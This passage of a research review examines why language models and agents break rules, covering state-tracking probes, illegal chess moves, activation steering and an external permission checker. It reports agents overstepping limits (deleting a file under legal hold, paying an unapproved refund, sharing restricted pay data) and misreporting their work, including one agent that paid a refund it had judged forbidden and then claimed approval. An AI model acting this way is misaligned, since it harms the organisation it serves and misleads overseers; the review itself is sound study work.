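The models' accuracy was nearly perfect up to about the length of the training sequences and then fell steeply. In the models that used the even-or-odd shortcut, the even-or-odd part of the answer stayed correct on longer sequences than the full order did. A probe for only the even-or-odd part could therefore miss that the model had lost track of the full order.

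Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently because the box prompts name every object and every change refers to objects by name. To locate the apple, a model can look up the last instruction that mentions it. This doesn't work for a sequence of swaps, because the result of swapping the first and third objects depends on which objects were in those positions, and therefore on all the earlier swaps.

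*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction when it ranks state-tracking problems by difficulty. In the easiest problems, facts never change. In the next kind, each change sets a new value directly, as when an instruction moves the apple to Box 1. In harder problems, the new value of one variable can depend on the old values of others, as in a swap. By this ranking, most of the box task is fairly easy, and so is tracking a file that an agent explicitly locks or unlocks. An instruction that flips a lock without stating the result is harder to track, because the outcome depends on the lock's earlier state.

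Training is another likely reason for the difference. The rearrangement models had to give the state after every step, while a general model reading about boxes rarely has to predict their contents before someone asks about them. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

A model can also compute a state in a single step if the state is simple enough. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers on the moves of a walker on a grid. The walker's position is the sum of its moves, and it could be read right after the first attention step. Recurrent networks, which carry a running state, predicted the moves equally well, but the position did not appear as a separate stage in their activations.

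### A right count and a wrong answer

A model can also give a wrong answer even when the information it needs is easy to read from its activations. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that contained it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14. The two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

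Linear probes on the last token could still predict the correct count for lists of 3 to 15 words. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in the count from the first layer onwards, including at layer 14 of 16, where the final answer emerged.

To trace the answer, Venkatesh applied the model's last output step to the activations at earlier layers, which shows what number the model would give if it stopped there. In layer 14 of Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP, the part that processes each token separately, changed the leading number from 12 to 8. The same change happened for lists of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 15 words.

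Venkatesh describes this as the MLP overwriting a correctly encoded count, but the number it replaced, 12, was also wrong for the list of ten. With the MLP switched off, the model still answered 8 for ten words, and its answer for twelve changed from 8 to 16. Venkatesh got better results in Llama-3.2-3B by replacing the output of a late MLP with its average output on lists of different words. The model then gave the right count for 8, 9 and 11 words, and was off by one for 10, 12 and 15. So in that model, information about the count was available to the output once the interference was gone.

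The probes may have been detecting something simpler than a count, such as the prompt's length. In every probed prompt, the number of repetitions equalled the length of the list, so information about length would have been enough. The two numbers differ when one of the ten apples is replaced with a banana. All five models answered that prompt incorrectly, but there were no probe results for it. When every word was "apple", the length of the list would have given the right answer, but three models failed to use it.

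Changing the prompt's format provides evidence that doesn't depend on a probe. With the same number of apples each time, Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, or when the prompt used a "how many" question. Llama-3.2-1B gave the correct count for ten repetitions of the digit 1 or 0, but not for any of the words that Venkatesh tried. These errors look more like failures to apply the count than a lost count, although they come from very small models and a single simple task.

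### Examples that lead a model to use what it represents

Worked examples in the prompt can change whether a model uses a representation. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, using small maps that the models had never seen. Each map, such as a four-by-four grid, has a fruit at every point. The prompt lists the fruits along a random walk of 48 to 80 steps but doesn't describe the map. A few pairs of fruits then illustrate a two-step move in one direction, and the model must make the same move from a new fruit.

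Earlier work had found that models represent such a map but still fail at the task. Matsutani and colleagues added as many as 32 complete demonstrations, each with its own walk, example pairs and answer. The fruits were in different places in every demonstration, so the model could not copy an answer from one to another. Accuracy improved in all nine models they tested.

To check whether the models had formed a better map, the researchers trained a probe that gives each fruit a point *z* in a space of two or four dimensions. It predicts that fruits *u* and *v* are neighbours with probability

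σ(β − ‖*z*ᵤ − *z*ᵥ‖²),

where σ turns any number into a probability and β is a learned constant. Fruits that lie close together in this space are therefore likely neighbours. The probe's AUROC was far above 0.5 and hardly changed with the number of demonstrations. The models represented the map about equally well with and without them.

The demonstrations did change where the map was in the activations, since probes trained on prompts with demonstrations could not decode it from prompts without them. The demonstrations also made the answer depend more on the map. When Matsutani and colleagues erased the directions that encoded the map, the probability of the correct answer fell further than when they erased random directions, and the gap was larger with demonstrations.

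Better use of the map is only part of the explanation. Matsutani and colleagues note that the models may also have learned shortcuts, such as ruling out unlikely fruits. The maps never changed during a prompt, so the experiment doesn't test whether examples help a model keep a state up to date.

Demonstrations from other games also increased the share of legal moves that general models made in Othello. The models may have made better use of a board they already represented, but the researchers did not probe for that representation in this test. The models may instead have learned which squares are usually legal. Picking an empty square at random already gives a legal move 41 percent of the time.

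The shift in the activations is a practical problem for monitors. A probe trained on short prompts may fail on prompts that contain examples, even if the model represents the same facts equally well. The monitor would then report that the model had lost track of the state, when only the state's location in the activations had changed.

### What can degrade when the state is assembled on demand

A degraded state suggests a record that becomes less accurate as a task goes on. The models in the box study seem to have no such record. They have the text, marks on individual words, and a procedure that combines some of these when a question requires it. Errors can arise at several points:

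- **The mark is too weak or too broad.** The tag on a removed object applies to every box. The more specific tag at the box number becomes harder to read as instructions accumulate, but the model doesn't use that tag for removals.
- **The lookup finds the wrong item.** When Tang and colleagues erased the mark that an object had entered a box, about 80 percent of the resulting errors named an object next to the right one in the text.
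- **The facts do not combine correctly.** CodeLlama lists a box's original contents or the addition, but not both, or loses track of which instruction came last.
- **The lookup never happens.** An agent about to change a file may not retrieve the fact that the file is locked, because nothing in its current step raises the question. No experiment here tests this case, but it follows from a design in which the query triggers the search.

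The last case isn't clearly either a state failure or an application failure. The model never worked out the relevant fact about the lock, so it neither held a false belief about it nor misapplied the rule to a correct one. A reminder to check the lock might be enough to prevent the violation, but it wouldn't correct a lock state the model had recorded wrongly.

Errors should also build up differently. If a model keeps a running record, one missed update makes every later state wrong. A model that looks back at the text can get one question wrong and the next one right, because the original sentences are still there. Longer tasks can still cause more errors, since they contain more similar items to confuse and more changes to put in order. Once the model writes a wrong answer into the text, later lookups can also retrieve it as if it were a fact.

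This affects how researchers should measure the share of violations due to a wrong state. If they require a probe to locate every object, they will count the state as wrong almost every time, even when the model answers correctly, because errors on single objects add up as errors on single squares do. That would leave almost no correct states for comparison, so the share would mean little. The probe should target the facts that decide the current action, at the point where the model chooses it, much as propositional probes read one statement at a time. Even then, a missing fact may mean that retrieval failed or that it never began. Writing the state into the prompt would make retrieval easier but would not ensure that it begins.

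## What changes when the state is written out for the model

Changing the prompt is a cruder intervention than editing activations, but it works on any model, including those whose internals are closed to outside researchers. If a model breaks a rule because it has lost the state, writing the state into the prompt should prevent the violation. Studies that try this often mix three kinds of help, which leave the model with different work to do. In the earlier example of Black's rook on a8 behind a pawn on a7:

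- **The current state.** The prompt shows where every piece stands. The model must still work out that the pawn blocks the rook.
- **The permitted actions.** The prompt lists every legal move. The model can copy one of them without using the board or the rules of chess.
- **The rule.** The prompt repeats that rooks can't jump over pieces. The model must still find out that a pawn stands on a7.

If showing the model the current board prevents illegal moves, it had probably lost track of the board. If only a list of legal moves helps, the model could have lost track of the board, misapplied a rule or done both.

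### Chess with and without the board

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, asked language models to choose a move in 1,000 positions from games between models. In one version, the prompt gave the last ten moves and the board in a one-line notation, with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. In the "blindfold" version, the models saw only the moves, as a conversation that averaged 47 turns, and had to reconstruct the board themselves. Each version was tested with and without a list of legal moves.

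The table shows the percentage of answers that were not legal moves. The last four models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Moves only | Board | Moves and legal list | Board and legal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.3 | 28.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7 | 31.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.7 | 35.8 | 3.9 | 10.2 |
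| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4 | 17.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 56.4 | 9.3 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3 | 14.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 13.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

All eight models date from 2025. Much stronger ones have appeared since, so these figures are weak evidence of how often late-2026 models make illegal moves.

Providing the board reduced every reasoning model's illegal moves by between 54 and 85 percent. Liu and colleagues read the blindfold answers of DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao and found that both models tried to reconstruct the board, with particular difficulty in conversations of more than 90 turns. Losing track of the board therefore seems to explain much of these models' rule-breaking in blindfold play. But they lost track of it in their written reasoning, which provides little evidence about their activations. Some answers may also have failed because reconstructing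 the board used up the 16,384-token limit.

The other four models made more illegal moves with the board than without it, by 1 to 11 percentage points. Without the board or the list, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B mostly continued from the last move in the conversation and did little to reconstruct the position. A familiar-looking continuation is often legal, so these models may have made legal moves without tracking the board. The two prompts also differed in other ways, since the blindfold version included an instruction to give a thorough analysis, while reasoning was optional in the board version.

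When the board is in the prompt, a model can still make an illegal move by misreading the board or misapplying the rules. In a separate test of 200 items, Liu and colleagues named a square and asked for the piece on it and all of that piece's legal moves. GPT-4.1 identified the piece 98 percent of the time, but about 11 percent of the moves it listed were illegal. Most of these errors therefore came after it had read the named square correctly, though it may have misread other squares that affected which moves were legal.

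Training had a large effect even though the information in the prompt stayed the same. When the prompt included the board but no list of legal moves, the small model Qwen3-8B failed to give a legal move in 90 percent of positions. After Liu and colleagues trained it on chess, it failed in 12 percent.

### Updating a written position

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, tested whether models can update a board they have just read. They gave six small models, with three to eight billion parameters, a position in one-line notation and one to five legal moves, and asked for the resulting position in the same notation. All six scored 0.0 percent.

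Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models lack an adequate internal model of how chess positions change. But writing out a whole position is harder than representing it well enough to choose a legal move. The notation also includes castling rights and two move counters, so a model could place every piece correctly and still give a wrong answer.

They also trained two of the models to solve chess puzzles by reinforcement learning. Without a list of legal moves in the prompt, the models learned nothing useful. With the list, it made little difference whether the prompt gave the current board, the history of moves or both. Similarly, in ChessArena, the list reduced illegal answers to about 5 percent or less even when the models never saw the board.

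### Illegal moves with the legal list available

In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), a model could make a move on each turn, or it could first request the board or the legal moves. It lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid action, or used ten conversation turns without moving. Its opponent chose legal moves at random.

Such failures ended 72 percent of games for the 29 models without special reasoning training, and 24 percent for the 15 reasoning models. The rates for individual models, from 30 games each, varied widely:

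| Model | Games lost through failed actions |
|---|---|
| o3 (low and medium effort) | 0% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 0% |
| o3-mini (low effort) | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 90.0% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. The percentages include malformed requests and games in which the model ran out of turns, so they are not illegal-move rates. A model could also make an illegal move without ever requesting the list.

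ChessArena provides clearer evidence that models give illegal moves even when the prompt lists the legal ones. When the prompt contained both the board and this list, Qwen3-235B failed to give a legal move in 10 percent of positions, and the small model Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct failed in 41 percent. Losing track of the board or misunderstanding a chess rule is not enough to explain these errors, because any move copied from the list would have been legal. Liu and colleagues attribute similar failures in full games to poor instruction-following, including answers in the wrong format.

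Kolasani and colleagues also varied the information that two reasoning models received. The scores below are the percentage of games won, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Information | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Board diagram and legal list on request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board diagram always shown | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal list always shown | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Both always shown | 71.7 | 96.7 |
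| One-line notation, legal list on request | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| One-line notation, no legal list | 36.7 | 86.7 |

With the board notation held constant, removing the list of legal moves lowered o4-mini's score by about 8 points and Grok 3 Mini's by about 27. When the notation also changed, o4-mini scored higher without the list (86.7) than with it (73.3), but the change in notation alone raised its score by about 22 points. Each score comes from only 30 games, so differences of ten points or less could be due to chance. The scores reflect how well the models played as well as whether their moves were legal.

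Notation complicates any test that puts the state in the prompt, because a model that still breaks the rules may have trouble reading that particular format.

### What an invalid action can establish

Alaswad and colleagues compared language models with trained agents on a game played with a row of five numbers. Players take turns to double or halve one number, rounding down, and a number that reaches zero disappears, so the row gets shorter. After several numbers had disappeared, the language models sometimes chose a position that no longer existed. Alaswad and colleagues describe this as "indicating a breakdown in latent row-state tracking", though their abstract uses the more cautious "consistent with".

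The reported rates of invalid moves are 9 to 10 percent for GPT-4o, 12 to 14 percent for DeepSeek-R1, and 5 to 8 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These appear to be shares of games, because they add up to 100 percent with the wins and losses. If so, the rate per move would be lower.

But the prompt showed the current row as a table on every turn, so the model did not need to remember how the row had shrunk. A model that chose a missing position may have relied on a row from earlier in the conversation, which would be a state failure, or it may have miscounted the positions in the current table. Answers in the wrong format also counted as invalid moves, regardless of whether the model had understood the row.

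Adding a list of valid moves would probably reduce all of these errors, but it wouldn't show what caused them, because the model would no longer need to track the row or apply the rules.

### A correct decision that leads to a violation

The same difficulty arises with agents. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied small models that carry out requests on a user's device. In one task, the agent receives ten requests to delete old files. It can delete each file, skip it or ask the user. The seventh file is under a legal hold, so deleting it is a violation.

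The researchers compared two versions that differed only in the third file. In the control version, this file was ordinary. In the other, it had also been under a legal hold, but the legal department had lifted the hold, so the agent was allowed to delete it. Two other tasks involved refunds that need a manager's approval and software packages that other code still uses. The prompts did not state the rules, so the agents had to infer them from each item's record.

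The correct precedent increased violations in all 13 open-weight models, released between August 2025 and September 2026. The table gives six of them.

| Model | Violations after an ordinary item | Violations after a correct precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.5% | 52.9% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 25.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.1% |
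| Seed-OSS-36B | 0% | 0.3% |

These figures come from the sampling setting with the largest effect for each model. At the setting that all 13 models shared, Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B committed no violations in either version. The effect also appeared outside the researchers' own tasks. On a public customer-service benchmark with one added rule, Nemotron-3.5 broke that rule in 237 of 384 episodes after a correct precedent and in 18 of 384 otherwise.

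The more closely the earlier item resembled the forbidden one, the more often it led to a violation. In the refund task, Qwen3.5-4B paid the forbidden $2,400 refund in 14 percent of episodes when the earlier approved refund was $210, and in 56 percent when it was $2,150.

Tian and colleagues then edited the record of what the agent had done. When they replaced its correct release of the third item with a skip, the agent skipped the forbidden item more often. The same edit to an ordinary item had about a fifth of the effect. The agents seemed to repeat their earlier decision on a similar item instead of checking the new one.

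Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the precedent's effect in every model tested, and more than restating the rule did wherever the two were compared. In Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of the forbidden action was measured directly. Restating the rule removed an estimated 16% of the increase caused by the precedent, with an uncertainty interval that included zero, while writing the status removed all of it. Instructing the model to check each item's status worked in one experiment but not in another, so it was not a reliable substitute for supplying the status.

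### State failure or application failure?

Supplying the state through status labels prevented most of the additional violations, but this is ambiguous evidence of state failure. Each decision concerned one item and one requested action, so a label showing whether the item is authorised comes close to showing whether the action is allowed. The label resembles a list of legal moves as much as a chessboard. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that it gives the agent the answer, and they attribute the failure to how the agents apply the rule to the item at hand.

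Their probe results only partly support this view. In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, a linear probe at layer 14 perfectly separated the forbidden item from an ordinary one, with or without the precedent. But it scored the item whose restriction had been lifted similarly to the forbidden one, because it detected the restriction marking that both items carried. A file is restricted only while its hold is active, and the probe doesn't show that the agents correctly represented whether a hold was active.

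The agents' written output suggests that they sometimes got the state wrong. When Tian and colleagues asked models for a one-word verdict before each action, most wrote "ALLOWED" before releasing the forbidden item. In one closing summary, Qwen3.5-9B reported that two large refunds had a manager's approval, when only one did. This would be a state failure if the model had applied the first refund's approval to the second before paying it.

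The closing summaries are weak evidence because the agents wrote them after acting. In one episode, Nemotron-3.5 judged a refund to be a violation, paid it anyway and later wrote, contrary to its own verdict, that a manager had approved it. The verdicts are better evidence because the agents wrote them before acting, but a mistaken "ALLOWED" could mean either that the agent had the wrong status or that it misapplied the rule to the right one.

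Each record contained the fact that decided the case, so missing information can't explain the violations. After Tian and colleagues trained 11 of the models on examples that paired lifted restrictions with active ones, violations nearly disappeared even though the prompt had no status labels, which confirms that agents could use these records.

To choose between the remaining explanations, researchers could train a probe to distinguish active restrictions from lifted ones and apply it just before the violation. Tian and colleagues removed the direction in which the precedent shifted the average activations at layer 14, but the precedent effect remained. This is evidence against that direction being the cause, though the agents could still have represented the restriction's status incorrectly elsewhere.

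### When the deciding fact is not in the prompt

Missing information can also lead an agent to break a rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, April 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, called "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay information that only managers and HR staff may see. Neither the file's name nor the tool's response reveals the restriction, so the assistant shares the file.

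Wu and Gong built 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 safe ones, and tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model committed a violation in 54 to 59 of the risky cases. The instructions probably contributed, since they told the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions.

When Wu and Gong added general company rules to the prompt but withheld the facts about particular people and files, violations in risky cases fell from 95 to 41 percent. With the rules added, the rate ranged from 25 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. The rules did not identify which file was restricted, so the improvement probably came from greater caution or from clues in the request. Wu and Gong counted violations in the safe cases but not refusals of legitimate requests, so it is unclear how often any added caution led agents to refuse those requests.

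They also propose an external checker called Sentinel, which keeps its own record of the organisation's people, documents and permissions. Before an agent's action takes effect, Sentinel can:

1. Translate the action into changes to the record, such as a flow of information from a document to a recipient.
2. Apply those changes to a temporary copy.
3. Check the copy against seven conditions, such as whether the recipient may receive the document.
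4. Allow the action, block it or ask the user for clarification.

Suppose an agent reads a document meant for a business partner, then a confidential financial report, and tries to email the partner a summary of both. Reading either document is harmless. Sentinel has recorded that the agent read the report, so it blocks the email, which could reveal confidential information to someone outside the company.

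Wu and Gong ran Sentinel on 599 completed action records that human reviewers had labelled. It blocked 267 of the 304 violations (88 percent) and raised false alarms on 5 of the 295 safe records (1.7 percent). It asked for clarification on another 10 violations, which counted as misses. A simple filter that searched the visible text for sensitive words and numbers caught 40 percent of violations.

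These results show what a checker can do in a favourable setting. Wu and Gong wrote the test cases, supplied the record of the organisation and designed the conditions that Sentinel checks. The record contained every relevant fact, but a real company's records may not.

A simulation tested how much the record's completeness mattered by randomly deleting people and documents from it. Sentinel caught every violation with the complete record, 87 percent with 90 percent of the entries, and 52 percent with half of them. Removing only the labels that show how widely each person or document may share information lowered the detection rate to 40 percent.

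## Rules broken although the model can state them

Wu and Gong's agents lacked the information to identify the restricted file. Other models have the rule in the prompt, repeat it accurately when asked, and still break it. These look like priority failures, but they count as such only if the model also has the relevant facts. The main study of these cases tests only whether the model can repeat the rule.

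### Research plans that outgrow their brief

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, asked seven models to write research proposals. Each of the 38 briefs, drawn from 24 scientific fields, gave an objective, five to eight hard constraints such as resource limits or minimum sample sizes, and three to five banned moves. The system prompt told the models to stay faithful to the brief and keep track of its constraints. Each model worked on every brief under four conditions:

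- **Single answer.** The model writes one proposal.
- **Neutral.** The conversation has six turns, and the user only says "Continue."
- **Pressure.** The user spends the six turns asking for improvements, such as "Make it more novel" or "Add one more component."
- **Checkpoints.** The user applies the same pressure, but the model has to go back over the brief after turns 2 and 4.

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to restate the objective, constraints and banned moves. The original conversation continued without the question or answer, so the test couldn't serve as a reminder. Across all the multi-turn runs, the last restatement was 97.3 percent accurate on average. Most of the shortfall came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers often hit a length limit. With a higher limit, its accuracy rose from 81 to 100 percent.

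A language model then scored how well each final proposal kept to the constraints, from 0 to 4. Kruthof counted any score below 4 as non-compliant. The "knows-but-violates" rate is the share of pressure runs in which the proposal was non-compliant but the restatement was at least 80 percent accurate.

| Model | Rate, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate, GPT-5.4 as judge | Single constraints not satisfied (Opus) |
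|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

The rates in the first two columns are high partly because a single stretched constraint makes the whole proposal non-compliant. With Opus as judge, 91 percent of the runs counted in the rate scored 3, meaning the proposal stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it. But the judge also missed real violations. Human raters found at least one in 8 percent of the single-answer proposals they read and in 37 percent of those written under pressure.

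Pressure doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. When Opus scored Flash-Lite's proposals turn by turn, 42 percent were already non-compliant at the first turn, 79 percent at the second and 87 percent at the fifth. GPT-5.4 received identical prompts and never exceeded 21 percent. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, since the longest conversation filled only 6.3 percent of the model's context window.

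### What a restatement leaves out

Kruthof cautions that the restatement test measures whether the constraints are available to the model when asked, not how much they influence its writing. The brief stayed in the prompt throughout, so a model could get a perfect score by copying the constraints from it.

The test also leaves out the facts the constraints apply to. To stay within a budget, a model has to track both the limit and the total cost of its proposal. If it adds a component without updating the total, it can exceed a limit that it restates correctly. That would be a state failure, because its representation of its own proposal would be wrong.

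Some of the results fit this explanation. The models broke 19.8 percent of resource limits but only 2.5 percent of prohibitions. A model can obey a prohibition by leaving something out, but to obey a resource limit it has to keep a running total. However, resource limits also conflict more directly with a user's repeated requests for additions, so a priority failure could also explain the difference.

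The prompts also asked the models to list the constraints and say whether the proposal met them. In the five commercial models, the judge found 282 cases of a stretched or broken constraint. The models listed 229 of these constraints and marked 223 as satisfied. This shows that they could usually state the rule, but it is only weak evidence that they had the facts about their proposals wrong. They never flagged any constraint as broken, whether or not the proposal satisfied it, so they may have marked everything as satisfied without checking.

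The checkpoints reduced Qwen3's rate from 55 to 36 percent, but Llama's only from 93 to 92 percent and Flash-Lite's from 76 to 72 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at 25 percent. They should have helped more if the models had simply lost track of the constraints. In another version, a separate model named the constraints that the current proposal broke, which comes closer to supplying the missing facts. Flash-Lite's rate fell by about 26 points, while the other three models tested showed no detectable change. These comparisons are imprecise, and the separate model may have named the wrong constraints.

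Models do not always recall rules this well, and a small model can lose track of them when they change. The constraints in Kruthof's briefs never changed, whereas *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B in conversations where users add and revoke constraints. The model followed 89 percent of the active constraints at the first turn and 65 percent at the eighth. When prompted to list its current constraints before each answer, it did worse, and its list was correct only 0.3 percent of the time. An exact match is a strict standard, but the model also invented constraints and never listed any as revoked.

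A model can also follow a rule that it reports poorly. For models trained to avoid certain ingredients in recipes, *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a trade-off between complying with a constraint and reporting it. So a model's ability to state a rule doesn't reliably show whether the rule affects its output.

### Predicting compliance before the model writes

In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's activations at the end of the prompt predict whether its response will follow a rule. They used five types of rule that a program can check: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a keyword a set number of times, include placeholders, and end with a given sentence. They combined each type with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé, and trained linear probes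 to predict compliance in four models released in 2023 and 2024.

They then added the probe's direction to the activations, a method known as steering, to see whether compliance improved. As a control, they added random directions.

| Model | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new rule types | Compliance, unedited | Compliance, random direction | Compliance, probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.77 | 0.52 | 57% | 55% | 59% |
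| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.83 | 0.56 | 61% | 54% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.50 | 58% | 56% | 64% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 71% | 63% | 74% |

The probes predicted compliance fairly well on new tasks. But when Heo and colleagues trained the probes on four types of rule and tested them on the fifth, the probes did little better than guessing. Expanding the set to 25 types of rule gave similar results. The probes had not detected a general signal that the model was about to break a rule.

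Part of the success on new tasks may come from recognising the type of rule. The scores appear to pool all five types, and some types are easier than others. Phi-3, for instance, always complied with the rule about how often to use a keyword. If its 71 percent compliance covers the five types equally, 355 of the 500 responses were compliant, and 100 of those came from this one type. A probe that recognised this type and treated all other prompts alike would have an AUROC of

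100/355 + ½ × 255/355 ≈ 0.64.

Phi-3's actual score of 0.88 is well above this, but differences among the other four types could explain some of the gap. These differences would not help a probe on a rule type missing from its training data, which fits the drop to near chance.

Steering raised compliance only from 57 to 59 percent in the smaller Llama model and from 61 to 65 percent in the larger one, a net reduction in failures of about 5 and 10 percent. These figures are slightly inflated because Heo and colleagues tested the direction on the same prompts they used to learn it. But they edited only the last layer, where edits to the board representation in chess and Othello models also had little effect. Editing the middle layers might do more.

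### Phrasing and the claim that the model "knows"

To find out what the direction represents, Heo and colleagues changed 20 prompts that banned certain keywords in three ways. They replaced the task with a more familiar one, made the rule easier, or reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. They measured how closely the resulting shift in the activations matched the probe's direction. In both of the Llama-2 models they tested, the shift from rewording matched it more closely than the shifts from the other two changes did.

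Heo and colleagues conclude that compliance depends heavily on how the model encodes the prompt, which would explain why rewording a clear instruction can make a model follow it. If so, some violations may begin as the model processes the rule, before any other demand conflicts with it. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 20 prompts and one type of rule.

The paper defines "knowing internally" as having information in the activations that correlates with success, and the models meet that definition. But the result doesn't show that a model detects that it is about to break a rule. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the prompt completely determined the response. Anything that encodes the prompt in enough detail could therefore predict the outcome.

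Suppose a model tends to overlook a ban on a word when the ban appears in the middle of a long sentence. A probe that detects this sentence structure will predict the violation, even if the activations don't represent the violation itself. One could test for this by training a probe on a different model's activations for the same prompts. If it predicted the first model's compliance as well as the original probe did, the signal would probably be a property of the prompt rather than the first model's assessment of its own behaviour.

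### Strengthening a rule by steering

If a model breaks a rule because the rule has too little influence, strengthening the model's representation of the rule should help. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tried this in four small models with rules about format, length and wording (*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*). Their direction represents the rule itself, whereas Heo and colleagues' direction separates compliance from failure.

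For each format rule, they ran the same requests with and without the instruction and averaged the difference between the activations at the end of the prompt. Scaling this average to length 1 gives a direction *u*. On a new prompt with activations *h*, they added *c* *u*, where

*c* = *z̄* − *h*·*u*

and *z̄* is the average value of *h*·*u* when the instruction is present. The edit therefore sets this component to the level it usually has when someone has stated the rule.

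When the prompt didn't mention the format rule, steering raised compliance from about 10 to 30 percent. When the prompt did state it, the four models complied 60 to 90 percent of the time without steering, and steering notably improved compliance in two of them. The written rule probably influenced those two less than it could have. The lack of improvement in the other two is harder to interpret, because an averaged direction can miss details. For example, the direction for a rule to end with a particular sentence blends the many different sentences used to compute it.

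When Stolfo and colleagues computed a direction from instructions not to use a certain word, adding it unexpectedly made the model more likely to use that word. They instead reduced the word's use by subtracting the direction computed from instructions to include it. So a model can represent a ban clearly and still become more likely to break it, because its representation of the ban also promotes the banned word.

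Steering is usually a poor substitute for stating the rule. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), Gemma-3-4B had to describe a word without using forbidden words, as in the game Taboo. It succeeded 34.0 percent of the time when the prompt didn't mention the restriction, 55.7 percent with an intervention on sparse-autoencoder features, and 91.2 percent when the prompt stated the restriction. Stolfo and colleagues found that steering also slightly lowered answer quality in most of their models and occasionally produced nonsense or repetition.

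### When two rules conflict

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, examined how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles instructions that directly conflict. In one example, the system prompt asks for at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. Models should give priority to the system prompt, but Llama usually didn't.

A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted whether the model would follow the first rule, the second or neither, with an AUROC above 0.89 pooled across the three outcomes. Pooled AUROC can be high just because some outcomes are more common. If the outcomes occurred 80, 15 and 5 percent of the time, a probe that ignored the activations and ranked the outcomes by frequency would score about 0.88. However, the scores rose sharply over the early layers, so the probe was probably using some information from the activations.

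Zeng also measured how much the words of each rule contributed, through attention, to the first token of the answer. In 26 percent of conflicts between the system prompt and the user, one rule made the chosen token more likely and the other made it less likely. The system prompt's rule made it more likely in only 11 percent of these cases. The corresponding figure for the majority's rule, in conflicts between a majority and a minority opinion, was 72 percent.

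This is more direct evidence of a priority failure than a restatement of the rule is, because it shows the higher-ranking rule affecting the model's choice but usually not deciding it. But it covers only the first token and leaves out the MLP layers, which could also influence the choice. The model may also never have learned to rank the system prompt above the user.

Zeng then tried to make the model follow the system prompt's rule by adding the difference between its average activations in the two kinds of conflict. The test used a single question about China's capital, with one instruction to answer in fewer than 5 words and another to use more than 30. This steering shortened the answer whichever instruction came from the system prompt. Zeng concludes that it strengthened instruction-following regardless of who gave the instruction. A direction that favoured short answers would also have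 shortened the answer in both cases.

### Harmful actions that the model can identify as harmful

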